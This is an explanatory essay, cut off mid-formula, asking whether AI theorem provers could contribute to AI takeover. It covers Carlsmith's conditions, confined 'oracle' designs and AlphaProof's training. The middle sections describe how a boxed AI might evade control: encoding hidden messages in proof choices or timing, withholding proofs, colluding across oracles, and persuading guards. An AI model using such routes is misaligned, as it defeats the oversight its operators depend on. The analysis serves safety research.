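# Do AI Theorem Provers and Proof Assistants Pose a Takeover Risk?

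## What theorem provers do and what a takeover would require

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a stated theorem without human help. A proof assistant is software in which a person, or another program, writes a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check it. Such software has been in development for decades. Work on the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) goes back to 1984, according to an Asterisk piece by Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, another proof assistant. Mathematicians were slow to take an interest, and in 2020 most of them neither used nor welcomed these programs, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* But by March 2026 Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, was telling his colleagues to expect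 AI that proves theorems better than they do (*Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad 2026).

Over roughly the same period, some researchers have argued that advanced AI could lead to a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. They are mostly concerned about general systems that act in the world. A program that only does mathematics seems different, although it may outperform people at a task that many regard as a high point of human reasoning. Whether such a program is dangerous depends on what it does and what a takeover would require.

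### Provers, proof assistants and language models

In the traditional form of automated proving, a programmer enters the axioms and a conjecture, and the computer searches for a proof. Quanta Magazine compares the process to asking whether a person can drive from Miami to Seattle. The program might follow every road out of Miami, then every road out of the cities it reaches, until one leads into Seattle. The computer scientist Daniel Huang told the magazine that the output looks like a pile of random data and that nobody will ever look at such a proof and understand it.

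The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. The user writes a proof as code, and the software checks whether each step follows from the ones before. It may suggest small steps, but in its basic form it does not come up with the proof.

A language model, a program trained to predict text, can write a proof in the ordinary mixture of English and symbols used in mathematics journals, but nothing in that process guarantees that the proof is correct. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) point out that developers train these models to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so a proof can appear flawless and still contain a blunder such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. They add that experienced readers have long judged human proofs partly by "smell", the superficial signs that tend to accompany bad arguments, and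 that flawed machine-written proofs can lack those signs.

Proofs that AI systems write in prose can also be correct. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research whose answers they had found but not yet published. Experts had to read the systems' answers to judge whether they were correct. Avigad reports that two commercial models did poorly, while Aletheia, a proving system from Google DeepMind, produced correct results for six of the questions.

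The categories overlap in practice. If a language model writes a proof in Lean's language and Lean checks it, together they form an automated theorem prover. Many current systems switch between prose and formal proof, drawing ideas from the mathematical literature and using the checker to test reliably whether a proof is correct. Four companies claimed gold-medal results on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, two using prose and two using formal proofs.

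### A small example

Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. Before a proof assistant can do anything with it, someone has to translate it into a formal language, a task that goes by the name of formalisation. The main difficulty here is the word "even". Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean users share, defines a number n as even if n = r + r for some number r. With that definition, a proof along the lines of the one in ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024), an introduction from the Zuse Institute Berlin, looks like this:

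```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha     -- a = s + s
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb     -- b = t + t
  use s + t                -- to show: a + b = (s + t) + (s + t)
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything before the word "by" is the formal statement that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. The rest is the proof. Since a is even, it equals s + s for some s, and likewise b equals t + t for some t. The third instruction gives s + t as the number whose double is a + b. The last two substitute the known values and rearrange the sum.

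Lean turns these instructions into one long expression, the proof term, which records every inference in full. *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook, covers both this method and writing the term by hand. A small part of the software, the kernel, accepts the term only if every step obeys the rules of the logic and the whole proves the stated theorem. This arrangement is called the "de Bruijn criterion", and the exercises in *Introduction to Lean*, a set of lecture notes, let students see it in practice by typing instructions and reading the finished term. Because only the kernel's check determines whether a proof is accepted, the rest of the system can be large and unreliable, and can include a language model. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for steps that the user has not yet proved. It leaves a trace in the term, so an audit of the axioms behind a theorem reveals it.

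A kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It has no access to what the person who wrote the statement had in mind. Another online library has an entry, *even_add_even*, that spells out the same theorem from first principles:

∀m ∀n (∃a m = 2·a) → (∃b n = 2·b) → (∃c m + n = 2·c)

In words, the theorem is that for all m and n, if each is twice some number, then so is m + n. Here an even number is defined as 2·a, while Mathlib uses r + r, and a reader can quickly see that the two definitions agree. If someone had mistyped the definition as n = r + s for some r and s, every number would count as even, and the kernel would still accept the theorem. Errors can therefore enter through the formal statement, or specification, even if the kernel works perfectly. The kernel itself may also have a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

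An ordinary computer can check the proof above in almost no time. The kernel looks at each step once, so the work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Finding the proof is harder because one line, and only one, needs an idea: the line that introduces s + t. A program without that idea could try s, t, s·t, s + 1 and so on without end. Long proofs need many such choices, and the possibilities multiply. If a program has 30 options at each step and the shortest proof takes 20 steps, there are 30²⁰ (about 3.5 × 10²⁹) sequences to consider. No computer can go through them all, so a useful prover needs some way of guessing which steps are promising, and machine learning has supplied one. For a statement as simple as the sum of two even numbers, search is already routine. As ZIB shows, a command built into Lean searches the library and suggests a one-line proof.

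Checking a proof by computer can still take substantial resources. In 2016 three mathematicians used a computer to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the first version of their proof took up 200 terabytes. Preparing a proof for the check can also take more work than the check itself. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalising a conventional proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it did, although AI tools are reducing that time. Even so, relying on human reviewers is often worse. Twelve mathematicians spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales later turned to proof assistants to settle the matter.

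### What a dangerous system would need

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the most detailed account of the conditions for a takeover. His six-step argument starts with the claim that people will be able to build a certain type of AI system by 2070, and ends with the claim that such systems will permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and he stresses that both numbers are rough. For a study of mathematical systems, the numbers matter less than his description of the dangerous type of system, which has three properties.

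The first requirement is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that give considerable power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He admits that the standard is imprecise, since the power that goes with a skill changes as society and technology change. Theorem proving is not on his list, though scientific research is, and the imprecision matters a good deal here because how much power a proof gives depends on what people have built on the mathematics.

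The second property is agentic planning, which means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own. The condition is otherwise fairly easy to meet. The objective may last for only a single task, and Carlsmith says explicitly that a system that can only answer questions may count.

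The third requirement is strategic awareness, which means that the models the system uses for planning must be broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans.

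Carlsmith requires planning and awareness as well as capability because power helps with almost any objective. A system that plans and understands this has an incentive to seek power, but a system that lacks either planning or awareness would not act on that incentive. In a 2022 talk, he contrasted power-seeking AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which do terrible damage but do not try to prevent the clean-up. He thinks the harm from an AI system that does not seek power would be much easier to contain, because the system has only the power it started with and does not resist correction.

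A fourth condition, a practical one, is access to the world. A system can act only through a network connection, tools such as a command line or a laboratory robot, or people who do what its output suggests. Carlsmith discusses limits on access mainly as a means of control. For example, a computer without internet access rules out certain kinds of hacking. He also warns that such barriers have to improve as systems do, since a sufficiently capable system might find a way out of an environment that its developers thought secure. He counts a system as deployed once it has influence in the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions.

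Writers on AI risk also sort systems by their access, into tools, oracles and agents. A tool returns an answer for a person to use and takes no action itself. An oracle is confined by its operators to answering questions. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. These terms describe how a system interacts with the outside world, while Carlsmith's planning condition concerns how it arrives at its output, so an oracle can still plan internally. Writers also disagree about whether commercial pressure tends to turn tools into agents.

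A system can meet some of the conditions for a takeover without meeting the others, as a chess engine shows. Engines play far better than any human, but skill at chess gives nobody significant power, so they fail the first condition. They may well meet the planning condition. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero and MuZero, two DeepMind programs that learned chess among other games, as agentic planners because they look ahead with a model of the game and choose moves that lead to a win. But a chess engine lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith writes that the models used by AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program for the board game Go, are limited to the board. The same is true of a chess engine, which cannot represent its processor losing electricity. Its access is also normally limited to returning a move.

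Klowden and Tao class traditional theorem provers with chess engines, as programs that solve a narrow range of problems by precise mathematical rules. Provers also search as chess engines do, with the statements still to prove in place of the board position and the permitted inferences in place of moves. A prover that looks ahead in this way probably meets Carlsmith's planning condition. So if provers are safe, it is because they lack awareness, access or useful power, not because they do not plan.

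Narrowness reduces the risk, but how much depends on what the system is good at. Carlsmith thinks a system skilled in one kind of scientific research, but not in hacking or persuasion, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. He also describes a dangerous narrow system, which specializes in breaking into computers and copying itself and could spread very widely without being good at anything else.

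### Three routes to harm

Carlsmith's conditions describe a system that causes harm through its own actions. This is one of three ways mathematical software could lead to harm, and the other two require less of the software.

To act by itself, the system needs everything described above: planning, strategic awareness, some form of access and a capability that confers power. Lacking any one of these is a serious obstacle. For example, a highly capable prover that models only formulas cannot represent a data centre, so it cannot have the goal of acquiring one.

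People can also misuse what the system produces. They supply the planning, awareness and access, and the system provides only the capability. If a prover found a mathematical shortcut through a widely used method of encryption, an intelligence agency or a criminal group could exploit it, even if the program had run once, on a computer without a network connection, and then stopped. The limits on such misuse are mostly human: how many people can obtain the result, how quickly others can repair the weakness, and whether laws and institutions hold. The consequences might be very grave, but power would pass to the people who misuse the output, so this would be an AI takeover only if AI systems later took that power from them.

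The remaining possibility is that the results make other AI systems more capable. The prover could then contribute to a takeover without meeting any of Carlsmith's conditions, because a different system would need to meet them. A prover's discovery could make AI training faster or cheaper. Theorem proving could also be used to train those systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and its developers' software adjusts it towards those that score well. This works best where the score is reliable and automatic. Marblestone, in Asterisk, observes that games like Go offer such a score but are too limited to teach much else, whereas scoring most written text requires human judgment, which is expensive and fallible. Mathematics has an enormous range of problems and software that can check proofs, so a developer can generate problems, have a model attempt them and reward the valid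 proofs without any human marking.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles drawn up by mathematicians for their discipline, describes the same mechanism and calls the feedback effectively unlimited. It also identifies the strategy's weak point, which is the assumption that ability gained by proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. The company Harmonic raised $75 million by arguing that training on mathematics would produce models that reason better elsewhere. Marblestone considers it an open question how much ability transfers. If little does, the third route consists mainly of discoveries that speed up training, but if a lot does, a checker that only accepts or rejects proofs could play an important part in producing a dangerous general system.

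### Harms to mathematics as a profession

Most of the Leiden Declaration deals with other subjects. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A smaller working group wrote the text over the following eight months. The Lorentz Center reports that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and an undated copy of its *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names.

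The working group sees five threats. AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments, which strain a review system that depends on volunteers reading carefully. Models draw on published work without proper citation, which undermines the custom of crediting results to the people who found them. Hiring and funding may come to favour the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage researchers who lack access to it or do not want it. Companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Research may shift towards questions that suit AI, and understanding could be permanently lost as a result. Students and early-career researchers stand to suffer most.

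Avigad gives an example. A team made up largely of early-career researchers had spent almost two years formalising Maryna Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Math Inc., a company that had contributed to the project and then gone quiet, secretly finished the formalisation with its proving agent, Gauss. The theorem was already accepted, and the team had taken on the work to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. Its leaders worried that a claim of completion would remove the incentive to do either. The company later agreed to share the credit and help improve the code.

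These harms are real, and a mathematician may have good reason to care about them more than about anything in Carlsmith's report, but they are not takeover risks. A researcher can lose credit for a theorem, a student can lose the habit of working things out, and a journal can fill up with proofs that no one can read, all without any AI system gaining control over anything outside mathematics. Two of the declaration's concerns, however, bear on takeover. Unreliable proofs matter once people rely on them to secure software or contain an AI system, and using formal proofs to train general models is the third route to harm.

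Apart from the professional harms, the question for each mathematical system is whether it poses a takeover risk anywhere near that of a general agent, either by acting on its own or by giving enough power to people or other AI systems.

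## A machine that only says whether a theorem has a proof

On Carlsmith's account, a system needs capability, planning, strategic awareness and some access to the world to be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a thought experiment in which a system has the first three to an extreme degree but almost no access. The system may be far more intelligent than people and hostile to them, but anyone outside learns only whether it has found a proof of a given theorem.

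The device appears at the end of Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue written mainly by Yudkowsky. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows.

### From answering questions to a single bit

One speaker, Alice, first proposes an AI that only answers questions. The other, Bob, replies that its safety would depend on whether its builders could give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to define formally. He adds that an AI that acts in the world might protect people from other dangerous AIs, but it is much less clear how one that only answers questions could do so. If people ask it for the code of an AI that acts, they again face the problem of making such an AI safe.

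Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the computer's circuits, and that a much more intelligent system might exploit this. So Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware.

Bob next worries that the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice decides not to tell it about people, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She cuts the answers down to a few bits, each a single choice between yes and no. Bob points out that the timing of an answer also carries information, so she makes the timing constant.

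Although the system now outputs very little, people still have to believe its answers. Alice wants to ask it which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI, but nobody could check the answer. Bob argues that the system might coordinate with AIs that do not exist yet and pick whichever answer makes a hostile AI more likely.

Alice's last proposal removes the need for trust. People choose a theorem in advance, and the system submits a proof in ZF to a verifier, a simple program that outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this complete system might work.

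Bob also thinks the machine is useless. Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and says the machine could take mathematics beyond what people would achieve in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead. But he says MIRI's AI research would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. Alice asks whether the system could suggest theorems too, such as the outline of an AI that builds reliable successors. Bob answers that this would give it a rich output channel again, which it could use to hide a trap in the design of future AI.

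In his closing notes, Yudkowsky advises anyone who proposes a restricted AI to spell out how they would use it to save the world. He thinks the details often reveal that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful.

### How much influence a yes or no gives

The safety half of this conclusion can be quantified by counting the patterns of answers the system can choose from. Suppose the verifier is sound, which real ones have not always been. The system can then produce a 1 only by submitting a valid proof. If it finds one, it can submit or withhold it, so it has at most two possible outcomes per question and at most 2ᵏ patterns of answers over k questions. The number is usually lower, because the system has no choice on theorems it can't prove. If people ask 20 questions and the system can prove 12 of the theorems, it can choose among 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, out of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576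 that 20 answers could form.

A proof that someone reads can carry much more information than a yes-or-no answer. In the short Lean proof about even numbers given earlier, the letters s and t are arbitrary. With a and b already taken, there are 24 × 23 = 552 ways to choose the two letters, which is more than the 512 patterns that nine yes-or-no questions allow. Five different letters from the full alphabet give 7,893,600 combinations, more than the whole series of 20 questions allows. A research-level proof leaves its writer many more choices in the names, the order of the steps and the comments, none of which affect whether the proof is valid. With 8,000 independent two-way choices, a system could encode a message of 1,000 characters in a valid proof. Paul Christiano (2010) warns in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain a threat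 that tricks its readers into giving the system more influence.

Timing matters for the same reason. If an answer could arrive at any second within ten minutes, its timing could carry about nine more bits, because there would be 600 possible moments. Christiano's version of the device always reports after exactly ten minutes.

The system could still withhold a proof, and people would find that hard to detect. A 0 may mean that the theorem has no proof, that the system failed to find one, or that it found one and kept it back. No advance in engineering will remove this ambiguity. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that a device which always answered correctly whether a statement is provable in basic arithmetic could also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes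 ZF set theory*, Scott Aaronson presents a simple idealised machine with 7,918 internal states. If a certain strong set of axioms is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF with the axiom of choice cannot prove that it does, so even a perfectly honest prover would return 0 on that question.

Even a single bit can matter a great deal if an important decision depends on it, so the number of patterns does not determine how much harm withholding can do. Suppose engineers have two designs for a power grid's control software, and plan to build design A if the system proves that it meets their safety condition, and otherwise to try design B. A system that prefers B can withhold the proof for A. But the verifier will not pass B unless B also meets the condition, so withholding the proof causes harm only if the condition leaves out something important and the system knows it. The argument for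 safety therefore depends on which questions people ask as well as on the size of the channel.

Questions can also be dangerous in combination. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies a "low-bandwidth oracle", which may answer only from a list of permitted answers. Suppose its operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. If both answer before either is rewarded, they can collude, each supplying half of a dangerous message. The operators can prevent this by checking the first oracle's answer, rewarding it and shutting it down before starting the second. This procedure suits theorem proving well because a verifier can check a submitted proof immediately, but if the system withholds a proof, the verifier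 has nothing to check.

Another of their designs deals with the motive for withholding. In a small, random fraction of cases, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic process scores it and gives the reward. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down without a reward before anyone reads its answer. An oracle that cares only about its reward then has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Applied to proofs, this design would give such a system every reason to submit what it finds. But it relies on an assumption about the system's goals, which Alice's device was supposed to make irrelevant.

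### Getting a whole proof out

The device would be much more useful if people could recover the proof itself without letting the system choose which one they get. Christiano describes a way to try. He imagines a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter, which reports whether it has supplied a valid proof. Depending on the result, the owner either destroys the genie or releases it into another world, where it can no longer affect people. The genie cares more about which of these happens than about destroying humanity. The owner uses a new genie for each question.

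The owner first asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a genie succeeds. Suppose this happens at four bits, and the only valid four-bit proofs are 1001 and 1100. The owner then asks whether there is a proof starting with 0 (no), 1 (yes), 10 (yes), 100 (yes), 1000 (no) and 1001 (yes). The result is 1001, the first valid proof in numerical order. No genie picked it, so no genie could hide a message in the choice of proof.

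This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also sketches a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. About 40 of them find the proof's length, each halving the range of possible lengths. About 40 more find how many random conditions must be added until only one proof satisfies them all, and the filter then lets that proof through.

The weakness is again that genies can withhold proofs. In the example, the genie asked for a proof starting with 10 could stay silent, and the owner would go on to find 1100. With a long proof, a group of genies could withhold every proof except the one they wanted people to read, including its hidden message. Each answer carries only one bit, but together the answers reproduce an entire proof, so limiting each answer to one bit offers little protection.

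For this to work, some of the genies would have to accept destruction. Commenters argued that they might, because similar systems could predict one another's behaviour without communicating and settle on a plan that benefits them all. Christiano replied that a genie that put its own reward before everything else would gain nothing from such a plan, and that giving an AI such a simple goal should be far easier than giving it human values. A commenter objected that keeping any goal stable while an AI rewrites itself might be the hardest part of the problem. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme does not work at all.

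A more recent forum proposal tries to reduce the system's freedom with interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier that can make random choices in secret. In a standard example, a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls differ in colour. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give the colour-blind person good reason to believe a claim they cannot check by looking.

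A well-established mathematical result shows that a fast verifier can, through a suitable exchange of messages with the system, check the solution to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous time. This includes negative answers, such as that no proof of a theorem is shorter than a given length. People could then ask for the shortest proof, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short. That question has only one right answer, so the system could not pass off a proof of its own choosing.

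It could still refuse to cooperate, which would push people towards asking something else. The proposal's author considers this a potentially fatal problem and offers two partial remedies. People could stop using a system they suspect of holding back, or they could commit in advance to a fixed plan of questions. But the first requires them to judge how hard a problem should be for a system more intelligent than they are, and a fixed plan might leave them unable to do anything important. It is also unclear how much extra computing the prover would need for the exchange.

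Neither scheme helps if almost every answer to the question is harmful. Christiano concedes that if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity, a cure that nobody had deliberately chosen would do so too.

### Risks that a narrow channel leaves

Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* deals mainly with oracles that answer in words, and the chief risk it discusses is social engineering, in which the system manipulates the people who talk to it. Armstrong cites role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and, in three of five attempts, persuaded the person guarding him to let him out, although the guard stood to receive $10 for refusing. An oracle could also offer brilliant technology with an undetected flaw, or become so important to the economy that people would not dare to switch it off.

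Armstrong thinks that restricting the system to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow persuasion considerably, but that the system could still steer human development through the content of its answers. He adds that a very intelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question people ask.

The provability device protects well against persuasion because nobody reads what the system writes. It is weaker on the other points. People could come to depend on a source of verified answers as much as on any other technology. Some theorems also reveal a lot about the world. For example, a statement that a particular operating system is free of a certain kind of bug has to include a description of that operating system.

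Armstrong nevertheless thinks oracles are safer than AIs that act freely. Physical confinement blocks many means of escape, though not persuasion. He also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Groups with opposing politics or religions would build very different values into an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) raises a less speculative concern, which starts from software that people already use. Sarma and Hay treat computer algebra systems, programs that solve equations or work out integrals, as primitive "math oracles", and recommend joining them more closely to theorem provers to make their results more reliable. In their view, a flaw in such a tool is not inherently risky while people use the tool only for mathematics, but it could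 become dangerous once the tool is part of a more general AI, which might exploit the flaw to give users answers that they cannot easily verify. A takeover would then require a general system that already intends to deceive people, and the mathematical component would be one of the weak points it exploited.

### Systems that know only mathematics

Alice's device is meant to contain an AI that may know about people and wish them harm. Other writers have asked whether a system that only does mathematics would ever know about people or want to harm them.

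One forum proposal describes a math oracle that improves itself. Its author thinks a careless version would be dangerous, because a system with the goal of solving problems could benefit from taking over more computers. The proposal therefore defines improvement so that real computers are irrelevant to it. A program's "strength" is the probability that it answers a randomly chosen question, with a valid proof, within a set number of steps. The builders ask the current oracle to find a stronger program and to prove both that it is stronger and that it shuts down when it has finished. They then repeat the process with the new program.

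Strength here means performance on an idealised computer, a mathematical object with no power supply, network or owner, so a program would not score higher by seizing a data centre. But the author admits that this does not guarantee safety, since the easiest way to build a strong program might involve general methods that also probe for weaknesses in whatever machine runs it. The proofs would cover the program's score and its shutdown on the ideal machine, but not its behaviour on a physical one. The author also says that people could easily use such an oracle to construct a dangerous agent by asking for one. One commenter was more optimistic, arguing that weaker provers will come first and should be good enough to help secure operating systems and compilers, so that a later oracle could break out only through a hardware flaw.

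In another exchange, a participant argued that an agent that thinks only about mathematics will not take over the world, because it does not need to know that the world exists and nobody can deduce the world's existence from first principles. A second participant agreed and suggested training the system without human data, as MuZero was. This participant asked whether the sceptics thought such a system would derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the basic rules of arithmetic.

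*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) develops the argument more fully, starting from the point that many facts could have been otherwise and cannot be found by reasoning alone. A system that has never encountered a human language cannot guess whether its dictionary should be Chinese or English, and it cannot work out the mass of the electron from logic. Any specific plan for acting on the outside world must contain many such facts, so a system that lacks them also lacks such plans. Drexler gives superintelligent theorem provers as an example of specialists that could be both narrow and powerful.

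This seems right as a point about logic, because the same mathematics is true whether or not the universe contains people. The replies concern real laboratories, where a system could pick up facts without deducing them. One critic noted that nobody knows how to keep a computer secure even against human attackers, let alone against a superhuman program running on it. Developers who have spent millions of dollars on a training run will measure the system, log in to fix errors and use machines with network connections. The same critic added that anyone using such a system for something important would probably need to understand its proofs, not just receive a yes or no, and this requires far more communication in both directions.

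The defender answered that careful developers could keep the data clean. Training on computer code as well as mathematics would be harder to make safe, since developers would have to strip out variable names and anything else that hints at the physical world. But the defender claimed only that a mathematical assistant slightly better than any human would be relatively safe compared with a general AI that knew about computers and people. Drexler also accepts that tasks can carry information about the outside world, and suggests restarting the system from a saved copy so that it does not accumulate what it learns.

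So the argument depends on the system receiving only mathematics in practice. A prover built on a language model doesn't meet this condition, because its training text describes the world. A prover trained from scratch on formal statements might meet it, as long as the questions it was given were also purely mathematical.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated a different question, whether mathematical ability can be separated from other abilities. Ngo's intuition was that a system trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use to make stone tools and deal with one another. Training a system to be very good at mathematics might therefore give it other abilities too, just as training it to drive red cars would also enable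 it to drive blue ones. Ngo saw some evidence for his view in the language model GPT-3, which could do several reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky thought a "shallow" prover, relying on a huge store of memorised patterns and a great deal of search, might be able to prove a theorem only slightly beyond human reach. He was more worried about a system that understood mathematics deeply. Even if he is right about that, a prover with an unused talent for manipulating people would still have to find out that people exist. The argument that a prover is safe because it lacks this knowledge may therefore hold even if Ngo's intuition about its abilities is wrong.

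### What anyone could do with the answer

Bob argues that the device is useless because the people trying to make AI safe rarely have an exact theorem whose proof would help them. Yudkowsky took the same position in his discussion with Ngo. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, pursuing it would "immediately trump everything else", although he still wouldn't know how to build the prover without killing everybody.

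In a later forum discussion of the claim, one participant wondered whether part of the safety problem could be stated formally, for example as the existence of a type of AI that never creates, while it runs, other systems that undermine its goal. A proof might then yield a design. The replies were discouraging. Suppose the theorem had to guarantee that an AI will place two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. To state it, someone would have to describe the world in a usable form, the consequences of each possible action, and what counts as destroying the world. Anyone who could do that would already have solved most of the problem. This objection is strong against theorems about safe AI in general but weaker against smaller results about particular components, which could be worth having even though nobody expects them to save the world alone.

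*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* suggests a use outside safety research: a mathematical AI could earn a very large amount of money to fund an international organisation that monitors and stops dangerous AI projects. The same AI could attack common forms of encryption and find unknown flaws in software. A commenter pointed out that the money could instead come from a billionaire or a government, in which case the prover contributes little to the plan. Another warned that a machine this profitable would attract thieves. The uses specific to mathematics are also the ones the system's owner could most easily misuse.

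Safety and usefulness need not always conflict so sharply. Much depends on how many valuable tasks have an exact specification, and software has more of them than most fields. *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes an AI that writes a program, such as a calculator app for a phone, and must also submit a proof that the program has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A proof assistant checks the proof. People end up with a working app, which is more useful than a 1 or a 0. But an app can contain millions of bits that the AI has chosen, so the limit of 2ᵏ patterns no longer protects users. Their protection then depends on how complete the specification is.

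## AlphaProof, a specialised prover

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, comes fairly close to the narrow mathematical specialist that Drexler describes, although it learned from computer code and ordinary mathematical writing as well as from formal proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July 2024, after it had solved problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes its design and training in enough detail to check a real prover against Carlsmith's conditions one at a time.

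### Learning to write formal proofs

AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes as input the text that Lean displays partway through a proof, which lists the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. It suggests possible next tactics, which are instructions such as "use s + t" in the earlier proof about even numbers. It also estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

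The team first trained the network to predict text, making roughly 50 passes over about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of public code and mathematics. They left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorise formal proofs of the problems they would later test it on. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a point in a human-written proof with the tactic the author used there.

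Reinforcement learning needs far more problems than people have ever written in Lean, so the team adapted Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's general language models, to translate ordinary-language problems into Lean. Experts formalised about 2,500 problems by hand to get it started. It then turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal versions. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly at the first attempt. Mistranslated problems could still be useful, because each is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

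AlphaProof helped improve the translator. When the team already had a trusted formal version of a problem, AlphaProof briefly tried to prove that a new translation was equivalent to it. Translations that passed became training examples for the next version of the translator, and the collection grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. This is a small but real case of a prover making another AI system more capable, though the translator only got better at translating mathematics into Lean.

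In the main stage of training, a scheduling program assigned AlphaProof problems, choosing at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. Lean checked the result. Each tactic subtracted one point, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a goal split into two parts that needed 3 and 7 tactics, the score from there on was −7, because only the longer branch counted. An even split into 5 and 5 would score −5, so the scoring favoured dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty. The software discarded failed attempts and trained the network on the successful ones, mixed with examples from Mathlib, which made up a tenth of the material.

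Translation took about 100,000 TPU days of computing and the main reinforcement learning about 80,000. A TPU day is one day of work by one TPU, Google's own chip for machine learning, so a single chip would have needed almost 500 years for both. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic research groups.

### Searching for a proof

The network's suggestions are often wrong, so AlphaProof combines them with a search. Starting from the theorem, it samples six tactics at a time and Lean tries them out. Each valid tactic leads to a new state, from which the network can suggest more, and the result is a branching tree of partial proofs. At each state s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

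Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

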